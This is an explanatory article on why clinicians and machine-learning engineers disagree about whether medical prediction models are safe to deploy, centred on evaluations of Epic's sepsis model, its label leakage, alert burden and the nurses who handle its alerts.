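# When domain experts and machine-learning engineers disagree about whether a model is safe to deploy

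## What "safe to deploy" means and who judges it

Domain experts, such as nurses, radiologists, lawyers or firefighters, sometimes disagree with machine-learning engineers about whether anyone should use a particular model. A model is a program that has learned from past examples to produce a prediction or a piece of text. It may be a hospital alarm, a chatbot or the software that drives a taxi. Most of the terms below come from medicine, which has the fullest vocabulary for these disagreements.

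Whether a model is "safe to deploy" depends on the staff, the patients or users, the way they work, and what would happen without the model. Older safety rules are based on the same idea. Under the U.S. Code, the safety of a medical device depends on the people it is meant for, the conditions of use on its label, and the probable benefit weighed against the probable risk of injury or illness. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The same alarm might be safe on a ward where a nurse has time to check every alert and unsafe on a ward where nobody does. Similarly, a mediocre model for reading X-rays looks worse when the alternative is a radiologist on call than when it is a night shift with no radiologist.

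AI researchers often use the word "safety" differently. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call assessment in the context of use "downstream" safety. They contrast it with "upstream" work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which typically concerns whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, regardless of how it will be used. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) disputes the assumption that safety is a property of models. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but argues that some safety measures do make sense inside the model. That seems right, since developers can train a model to refuse questions about bombs, but it settles little here because training a model can't establish whether a hospital ward can cope with forty alerts a day.

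### Two kinds of judge

A domain reviewer judges a model from knowledge of the work it will be used for, whether clinical, legal or operational. A technical team is the engineers and data scientists who build, tune or measure the model, at a vendor or inside the institution using it. Technical teams normally look at scores on a test set, a batch of past cases with known answers that they kept out of training. Domain reviewers tend to look at individual cases, at work routines, and at what happens once the output is on somebody's screen.

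For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about what doctors should know before they use a model. The clinicians wanted to know which patients the model had been trained on and when a result was good enough to act on. They found an overall accuracy score of little use. One pointed out that a model with a high score is still no good if it has the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for the question at hand. The participants did not agree on when performance was acceptable.

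A second reading of the same interviews, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, found the AI experts concentrating on performance metrics and the clinicians on fitting the output into their existing work. It also turned up a habit that no test set covers. Faced with an unusually fit 80-year-old, one clinician would type in an age of 70 to see how a more vital patient would respond to the treatment. To an engineer that is false data. To the clinician it was interpretation, and properly a doctor's business. (The researchers found their sixteen participants largely through their own networks, so the interviews illustrate the two outlooks without showing how common either is.)

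Some people belong to both groups. Physician-informaticians are doctors who also build or evaluate clinical software, and biomedical informatics units inside medical departments combine the two kinds of work. Members of two such units, at the University of California, San Diego and at Stanford, worked with statisticians and epidemiologists on *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a guide to 32 performance measures. The guide states that good statistics alone cannot justify using a model on patients.

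Domain reviewers also disagree among themselves. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), mental-health experts rated AI responses on five-point scales, and the gaps between raters reached 1.69 points. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where the safety rules are clearer than elsewhere. Individual raters leaned consistently one way, and in interviews they turned out to be applying different clinical frameworks. A statement that clinicians consider a model unsafe may therefore reflect the views of only some of them.

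### What the numbers mean

A model that predicts which hospital patients have a condition learns from labels, which are recorded answers such as the diagnoses in patients' files. Testers also check its predictions against labels. The model gives each patient a score and flags those who score above the alert threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is the figure a nurse answering the alarm will notice.

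If the hospital runs a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, the result depends heavily on how many of them have the condition.

| | 5% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 50 | 10 |
| True alarms (80% of cases) | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms (10% of non-cases) | 95 | 99 |
| PPV | 40 of 135, or 30% | 8 of 107, or about 7% |

The model is the same in both columns. At 5% prevalence roughly one alarm in three is real, and at 1% roughly one in thirteen. The general formula is

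PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

and rare conditions make it bite hard. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, tell of an 18-year-old blood donor who had tested positive for HIV some twenty years earlier. The test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%. But only about 2 in 10,000 women like the donor carried the virus, so the chance that the donor was infected was around 4%.

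By contrast, AUROC (also called AUC or the C-statistic), the score that technical teams quote most often, does not depend on how rare cases are. It is the chance that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, so the calculation always compares one case with one non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the model in the table gives only two scores, "flag" and "no flag". It scores the case above the non-case when it flags only the case, which happens in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs. The two tie, both flagged or both unflagged, in another 26% of pairs, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85 in both columns.

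Romero-Brufau and colleagues conclude that AUROC can mislead hospitals choosing an early warning score, a tool for spotting patients who are about to deteriorate, because deterioration is rare, at about two cases per 100 patient-days. They compare two hypothetical scores. The first has an AUROC of 0.93, catches 85% of deteriorations and produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients. The second has an AUROC of 0.88 and catches 70%, but they prefer it because it produces only six alerts. Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC is not misleading, because it measures ranking and should not be expected to measure anything else. But they add that there is no AUROC value above which a model counts as useful. Neither group would decide whether to deploy a model based on its AUROC.

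A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk turn out to be cases. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, by 2011, it was predicting an average risk of 7.6% when 2.8% of patients died. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, had not systematically worsened.

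External validation means testing a model on people or places whose data was not used to build it. Scores usually drop. For 104 models of cardiovascular disease discussed in the same paper, the median AUROC was 0.76 in the data the developers used and 0.64 in outside data. About a third of the drop occurred because the outside patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

A silent trial is closer to real use because the hospital runs the model on live data, without showing its output to staff. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that detects obstructed kidneys in infants. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The infants' ages and the mix of left and right kidneys had shifted, and the image format had changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91. But a silent trial can still be a technical team's test, even though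 it takes place in a hospital. Of the 75 trials covered in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, the great majority reported AUROC and similar metrics, and far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was clinically true of the patients at the time.

### Five things to disagree about

Two people can accept all the same test results and still disagree about deployment. They may differ over the label, the population, how to weigh one kind of error against another, how staff will behave around the tool, or how much evidence is enough. Readers can use this list to compare the eight cases that follow.

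A model's measured safety depends partly on who supplies the label, the recorded answer it is scored against. In a study cited by Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, seven expert radiologists checked the same 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, and all seven agreed on 52 of them. A model's score against one radiologist's readings therefore depends partly on which radiologist was chosen. For chatbots, the label is often a rating, sometimes supplied by another language model. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), automated judges credited chatbots with appropriate uncertainty more often than clinicians did, so the chatbots looked safer than they would have by a clinician's standard. Hospitals and the vendor of the Epic sepsis model, the first of the eight cases, also disagreed about what to count.

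How well a model performs can depend on which patients it is used for. Van Calster and colleagues also report a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. Every model tested had a higher AUROC at the specialist centres. A developer who tested a model there and a doctor at a regional hospital could therefore disagree about how well it works, and both be right about their own patients. A model can also be used for a different purpose from the one intended. Mingels and colleagues mention a tool for estimating whether breast cancer will return after treatment is complete, which others used to choose the initial treatment.

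Choosing a model's decision threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each case caught. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The commonly recommended threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries, when asked for a threshold, gave answers ranging from 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). None of those clinicians had made a statistical mistake. Technical teams also decide how to weigh these errors, perhaps without noticing. A team that sets the threshold where sensitivity plus specificity is highest has treated the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. A measure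 called net benefit, which weights false alarms at a stated rate and subtracts them from true catches, at least makes the choice explicit.

Whether a model is safe depends partly on how staff respond to it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can be accurate after deployment and still harm patients, through what they call self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a model may predict that some patients will probably die whatever their doctors do. If the doctors then withhold treatment and the patients die, the records show a correct prediction. Conversely, if an alarm prompts treatment that works, the patient never gets sick and the alarm looks false. Accuracy figures collected after launch can therefore make a harmful model look good or a useful one look bad. Staff may also ignore warnings about how to use a model. When the AI experts in the Dutch interviews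 proposed pop-ups against using a model outside its scope, some clinicians doubted that anyone would read them.

**How much evidence is enough.** Regulators often authorise medical AI before anyone has shown that it helps patients. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that, of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved. Van Calster and colleagues hold that even good results at dozens of hospitals don't guarantee good results at the next one. Someone therefore always has to decide when to stop asking for more evidence.

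Domain reviewers face a particular difficulty because their evidence often begins as a handful of bad cases. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) does not accept isolated case reports as scientific evidence that a device is safe or effective, but it lets regulators consider them when identifying a device whose safety is questionable. That seems a sensible rule well beyond medicine, since a few cases can justify suspicion but are not enough to establish safety. It still leaves open who decides when the suspicion has been answered. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* observes that the developer and the regulator usually negotiate what counts as "acceptably safe", which gives the ambulance crew no obvious role in the decision.

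## The Epic sepsis model: hospitals and the vendor measure different things

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by an out-of-control response to infection. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and about 270,000 people die, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Antibiotics and fluids help most when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs fit many other illnesses, and doctors are often sure of the diagnosis only in hindsight.

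The Cleveland physician Tarabichi warned in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (2021) that hurrying emergency doctors also leads to more misdiagnoses and unnecessary antibiotics, as happened with an earlier push to treat pneumonia faster. A sepsis alarm therefore has to come early and be right often enough that staff keep responding to it.

Epic Systems makes the electronic health record that more than half of US hospitals use, and it offers a sepsis alarm within that record. Hospitals began adopting version 1 of the alarm in about 2017. The Food and Drug Administration did not have to review it first, and no central body collected reports on how well it worked, so hospitals decided for themselves whether to check it.

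### How version 1 worked

Epic's technical team built version 1 from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model is a penalised logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds of statistical model. It multiplies each item in a patient's record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an item from the record, such as a pulse rate or the presence of a drug order, and each b is its weight. "Penalised" means that training discourages large weights, so that the model doesn't fit coincidences in the training data. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), an evaluation from Colorado, lists the kinds of input: demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing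 informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the team considered hundreds of variables and kept 50, including medication orders. The software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

Epic took the model's labels partly from billing. Karandeep Singh, a physician then at the University of Michigan, explained in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted cases billed as sepsis and set the onset as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Hospitals bill differently, so the same illness could count as sepsis at one hospital but not at another. Tarabichi describes the label slightly more fully, as a diagnosis plus either a sepsis-specific order or a completed charting form, with the model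 trained to fire six hours before that.

A model trained this way can test well by detecting what doctors already suspect. Suppose a doctor thinks at noon that a feverish patient may have a serious infection, and orders antibiotics. Past sepsis patients usually had such orders in their records, so the model gives the order a positive weight and the patient's score jumps. At four o'clock the doctor, now surer, places a sepsis-specific order, and after discharge the hospital bills for sepsis. Anyone testing the model on this record will find a high score hours before "onset" and count it as a successful early warning, even though the doctor had suspected the infection since noon.

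Unrecognised sepsis produces the opposite error. Nobody orders antibiotics, so the score may stay low. If nobody ever diagnoses the sepsis, the hospital doesn't bill for it, the label is "no sepsis", and the low score counts as correct. Such a test can hide the cases in which a hospital would want an alarm.

Researchers call the first problem label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, gives Epic's antibiotic input as an example, along with a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether people were taking drugs for it.

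### The 2021 Michigan study

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1. Singh, who chaired a committee overseeing machine learning at Michigan's health system, found that no independent group had checked the figure. In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published an external validation covering 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019.

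They replaced Epic's label with a definition closer to the ones used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Patients counted as having sepsis if they had a diagnosis code plus signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of one another, or if they met the CDC's surveillance criteria. By this standard, 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%, involved sepsis, and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

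At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. It flagged 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Its PPV was 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Finding one patient who would develop sepsis within the next four hours would have taken 109 evaluations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

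The Michigan team also compared the alerts with what doctors were already doing. They counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis onset or within three hours after it. Of the patients the model missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway. The rest of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Sepsis cases | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
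|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Model raised no alert | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

Most of the correct alerts concerned patients whom doctors were treating in time. The model could have helped only with the 183 patients, 7% of all sepsis cases, whom it flagged and doctors had not treated promptly. Pew describes the 7% as the share of late-treated patients whom the model identified, but that share was about 21% (183 of 867). Whether the chance to treat 183 patients sooner justifies 6,128 false alarms depends on how a hospital weighs the two, which net benefit addresses.

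### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently, had not calibrated the model for their own patients and had overlooked two published studies. It also said they had set a low alert threshold, which would produce more false alarms.

The complaint about the threshold is weak. Michigan used a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than two-thirds of cases. Neither the threshold nor calibration could have changed the AUROC, which measures only ranking. Retraining the weights on Michigan's patients might have helped, but Dutta and colleagues describe version 1 as having fixed weights.

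Epic had a better point about the comparison. Its staff compared the model with SIRS, an older checklist that counts signs of inflammation such as an abnormal temperature or pulse. Barey told Siwicki that, in Epic's own analysis, the model identified about 10% more septic patients in the relevant period than SIRS and alerted for 27% fewer patients. Epic's findings and the hospitals' could both be correct. Version 1 might satisfy a hospital replacing a checklist that alerts too often, but it would disappoint one hoping to find patients its doctors had overlooked.

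The central disagreement was about definitions. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis. On Twitter, Singh asked people to stop "dunking" on the company. But Singh maintained that the billing-based definition Epic had used to calculate its AUROC was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients or health systems.

### Scores from before treatment began

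The 2021 study left the echo problem partly open. It used scores from before patients met the sepsis definition, but by then many doctors had already ordered tests or drugs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) moved the cut-off earlier. The team, also at Michigan, included computer scientists, doctors and a nurse. The study covered 77,582 hospitalisations, 3,766 of them involving sepsis, and used four signs that a clinician might suspect sepsis: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. (Lactate builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen.) In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these signs came before the patient met the definition.

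The researchers then calculated the model's performance three times, using fewer of its scores each time.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis definition was met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Of the four signs, blood cultures made the most difference. When the researchers kept only scores from before a culture order, the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 when they kept only scores from before fluids. Sending blood to the laboratory reveals what a doctor is thinking, though most accounts of this model focus on antibiotics. Jenna Wiens, the computer scientist who led the work, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of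 the model's data probably encoded clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

Part of the drop may occur because patients have fewer test results early in a stay, which gives any model less to work with. Kamran and colleagues tried to adjust for this. Even so, judging by its performance at Michigan, version 1 would be of very little use to a hospital that wanted warnings before its doctors had noticed anything.

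Epic replied that other hospitals, with different workflows, had published good results. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that the model had cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% in one study and got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner in another.

The 44% comes from a before-and-after comparison. Dutta and colleagues doubt it because an alarm that makes staff more alert to sepsis may also lead them to diagnose milder cases, a problem that affects many such studies. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis patients in a year and 100 die. The next year it also diagnoses 250 mild cases, all of whom survive. Mortality falls from 10% to 8%, although the same number of people have died. The figure for antibiotics has much better support because it comes from a randomised trial.

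### The MetroHealth trial

MetroHealth, a safety-net health system in Cleveland, treats many patients who could not easily get care elsewhere. Before showing version 1 to anyone, it formed a committee of emergency doctors, infectious-disease specialists, pharmacists and informatics staff, and ran the model in the background for nine months. The committee tested the model against a label of its own, a suspected infection followed by death or at least three days in intensive care. At a threshold of 5, sensitivity was 89.5%, specificity 68.4% and PPV 27%. Tarabichi, who led the work, reports that the alert came before antibiotics 53.6% of the time. In the remaining cases it would have been too late to speed up the first dose, but the committee decided that the earlier alerts made a trial worthwhile.

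*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned adults arriving in the emergency department to two groups between August and December 2019. The model scored patients in both groups. When a score in the intervention group crossed the threshold, a flag appeared on the department's patient board and the software notified a pharmacist. For the control group, the software recorded the alert without showing it. The analysis covered 598 flagged patients, 285 with visible alerts and 313 with hidden ones.

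Patients with visible alerts received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days against 22.5. Doctors did not give antibiotics or fluids to more patients, so the faster treatment did not come from treating everybody.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Within 28 days, 17 patients (6.0%) died in the group with visible alerts and 31 (9.9%) in the other group. If the alerts made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 8 times in 100, which is above the usual cutoff of 5 in 100 for statistical significance. The headline of Case Western Reserve University's *Early-warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates* (2021) is therefore stronger than the data support. Barey told Siwicki that the patients "lived longer" and had shorter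 stays, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own. According to Barey, the trial also ended early. Trials that stop early because the results look good tend to exaggerate benefits.

### Why both results can be true

Michigan's researchers found that version 1 was poor at identifying sepsis, while MetroHealth's found that showing its alerts helped patients. Differences between the patients explain some of this. MetroHealth used the model only in the emergency department, where patients range from people with sprained ankles to people in septic shock, so the sick are easier to pick out. Michigan's study covered people admitted to a large referral hospital, many of them already seriously ill. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 encounters,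 in which version 1 performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

The labels also differed. MetroHealth calculated the model's sensitivity among patients with suspected infection, whom it identified from cultures and antibiotics. Doctors were already concerned about these patients, so high sensitivity among them does not mean that the model could find patients nobody was worried about. The measure still suited MetroHealth's purpose, which was to treat suspected sepsis faster.

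The trial measured the effect of an alert on a team, and an alert can help a team even when one doctor already suspects sepsis. In Kamran and colleagues' data, the first sign of suspicion was most often a lactate test, which doctors may order some time before they decide on antibiotics. An alert at that point adds little to what the doctor knows, but it may be news to the pharmacist. At MetroHealth, the median time from alert to antibiotic order fell from 1.4 hours to 0.6, and the time from order to first dose fell from 0.7 hours to 0.4. Better prediction alone cannot explain why patients got the drug sooner once a doctor had ordered it, so the pharmacists probably deserve some of the credit. The trial cannot show how much, because the flag and the pharmacist notification always came together.

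Tarabichi similarly argues that other researchers had tested the model in isolation, while MetroHealth tested whether it improved care. That is fair, but it does not help a hospital that turns on the alarm without changing anything else. MetroHealth's trial also did not include patients on ordinary wards.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled external studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65 for version 1, well below the range Epic reported. Results varied so much between sites that the average is a poor guide to how the model performs at any one hospital.

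### Version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The new model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own patients' data.

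Epic also changed the label to Sepsis-3, an international definition that the company said had not existed when it built version 1. In its usual computerised form, Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, identified from a body-fluid culture and antibiotics, and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ dysfunction. This is a clear improvement on billing codes, but a patient still counts as a case only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics, so sepsis that clinicians never treat goes uncounted.

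In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The team included Wong and Singh from the 2021 study and Tarabichi from the MetroHealth trial. They set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
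| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per patient encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 also relied less on clinicians having already suspected sepsis. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Wong and colleagues note that the developers of some other systems, including Sepsis Watch and TREWS, have generally reported higher figures.

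The alert burden was still heavy. At Michigan, staff would have had to handle about 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

The exclusions also affect the model's measured sensitivity. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet, because such scores are unreliable. The analysis therefore left out patients who became septic during that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would reduce the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Excluding them is defensible, since an emergency doctor might not need an alarm for a patient who arrives septic. But a hospital should not expect the model to catch 60% of all its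 sepsis cases.

Staff at all four sites could see the alerts during the study, so some predictions may have been self-fulfilling, because an alert might prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that are part of the Sepsis-3 label. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

### One model, three definitions

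Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, avoided that problem by running version 2 silently. Dutta and colleagues trained it on about 250,000 of the health system's own past encounters, then recorded its scores for 198,494 new encounters at nine hospitals in 2024. They compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, Medicare's definition for reporting hospital quality, and the CDC's definition for surveillance.

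There were 5,832 sepsis cases under the Sepsis-3 definition, 3,881 under the CDC definition and 2,366 under the Medicare definition. The AUROCs were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively. At thresholds balancing sensitivity against specificity, the PPVs were 11.4%, 5.9% and 6.8%, respectively. The Medicare definition gave the highest AUROC, but about 14 of every 15 patients flagged did not have sepsis by that definition. An engineer and a nurse could each quote one of these figures accurately and judge the model very differently.

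The model was also worse at predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours in intensive care, where almost everyone is very sick, than in the emergency department (AUROC 0.76 versus 0.90). No threshold gave a PPV above 50%. Dutta and colleagues repeated the Michigan test for echoes and, unlike with version 1, found no significant loss of performance before treatment. But when they removed all scores after the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

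The unit of counting can change an evaluation's results as much as the definition does. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 without local training at Tufts Medicine, a hospital network around Boston. When they judged each hospitalisation by its highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what ward staff would experience.

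Wong and colleagues recommend the popular remedy of silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. In Tuttle and colleagues' Tufts data, an eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful. A hospital that silences alerts to reduce noise should check which ones it is losing.

It is also unclear whether the warnings come early enough. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning came 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, but doctors reading a case may act sooner than doctors on a busy ward. In the four-system study, version 2's correct alerts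 came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians' first relevant order, depending on the site.

### What each side got right

Epic was right that its AUROC and Michigan's measured different things, and that a hospital's response to an alert affects the alert's value. The MetroHealth trial is good evidence for the second point, at least in an emergency department with pharmacists on hand. The hospital reviewers were right about the label, because a model that predicts when doctors will act on sepsis is a poor substitute for one that predicts sepsis. Epic's change of definition suggests that its technical team came to see the need for a better target.

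Neither side has shown that version 2 saves lives. The four-system study was not designed to measure deaths, and at Mass General Brigham clinicians never saw the scores. Many hospitals have kept version 1. In May 2025 Epic reported 125 organisations using version 1 and 78 using version 2. By August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals had version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still running version 1.

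## Nurses and AI tools: sepsis alerts and eye screening in Thailand

A hospital can use a sepsis model's PPV to work out how many alerts will be false, but not who will check them, how long that will take, or which other patients will have to wait. Nurses do most of this checking, and they sometimes judge a tool very differently from the people who validated it. Some nurses in American hospitals have complained that sepsis models issue alerts too readily. Nurses using an eye-screening model in Thailand had nearly the opposite complaint, that its engineers had been too careful.

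### A flagged patient with leukaemia

In 2023 Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal about a patient whom an algorithm had flagged for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. But she understood that nurses had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an exception, and that a nurse who wrongly overrode an alert could face discipline. So she drew blood, which added to the patient's costs and carried a risk of infection. The test came back negative, according to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review.

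UC Davis described its rules differently, telling the Journal that it recommended the protocol but did not require it, and that a nurse with strong doubts should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor. It said it did not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they had blatantly gone against standards of care. Both accounts may be sincere, because if a nurse has to find a doctor before overriding a recommendation, following it is often easier.

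The negative test is weak evidence against the model. Leukaemia can cause false alarms because it disturbs the white blood cell count, which doctors and sepsis tools use as a sign of infection. But it also weakens the body's defences, which makes a missed infection more dangerous. A hospital that accepts seven false alarms for every real case, roughly the rate Michigan found for Epic's first model, should expect most of these blood tests to be negative. Beebe's complaint that the alert came without an explanation is stronger: "I can't know why. I just have to do it." Without an explanation, a nurse cannot tell whether the model accounted for the leukaemia.

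### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Automatic sepsis alerts at Duke University Hospital had worn staff out without improving outcomes, so in 2016 a team of clinicians, statisticians and engineers started work on Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model (a neural network with many layers). Every hour it estimates each emergency patient's chance of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. From November 2018, nurses on the hospital's rapid response team, who also attend to deteriorating patients elsewhere in the building, monitored the scores on a tablet. If a patient was at high risk or already met the criteria, the nurse read the chart and phoned the emergency doctor, who decided whether to treat.

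*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team fitted a model to the people who would use it. The team ran the model silently for three months, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases. They chose the alert threshold partly based on how much one nurse could handle, and settled on no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and about seven were at high risk. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees.

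The nurses also did a lot of work that nobody had planned. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of them and seven emergency doctors a few months after the launch. The nurses had learned to cover several patients in one call and to avoid phoning around shift changes. They asked whether it was a good time to talk, and mentioned something from the chart to show that they had read it. They were phoning senior doctors they had no working relationship with, and some of those doctors worried at first about malpractice suits if they declined to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call what the nurses did "repair work". The new tool had disrupted how staff dealt with one another, and the nurses fixed this through work that hospitals often overlook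 and that a study of the model's accuracy would not have recorded.

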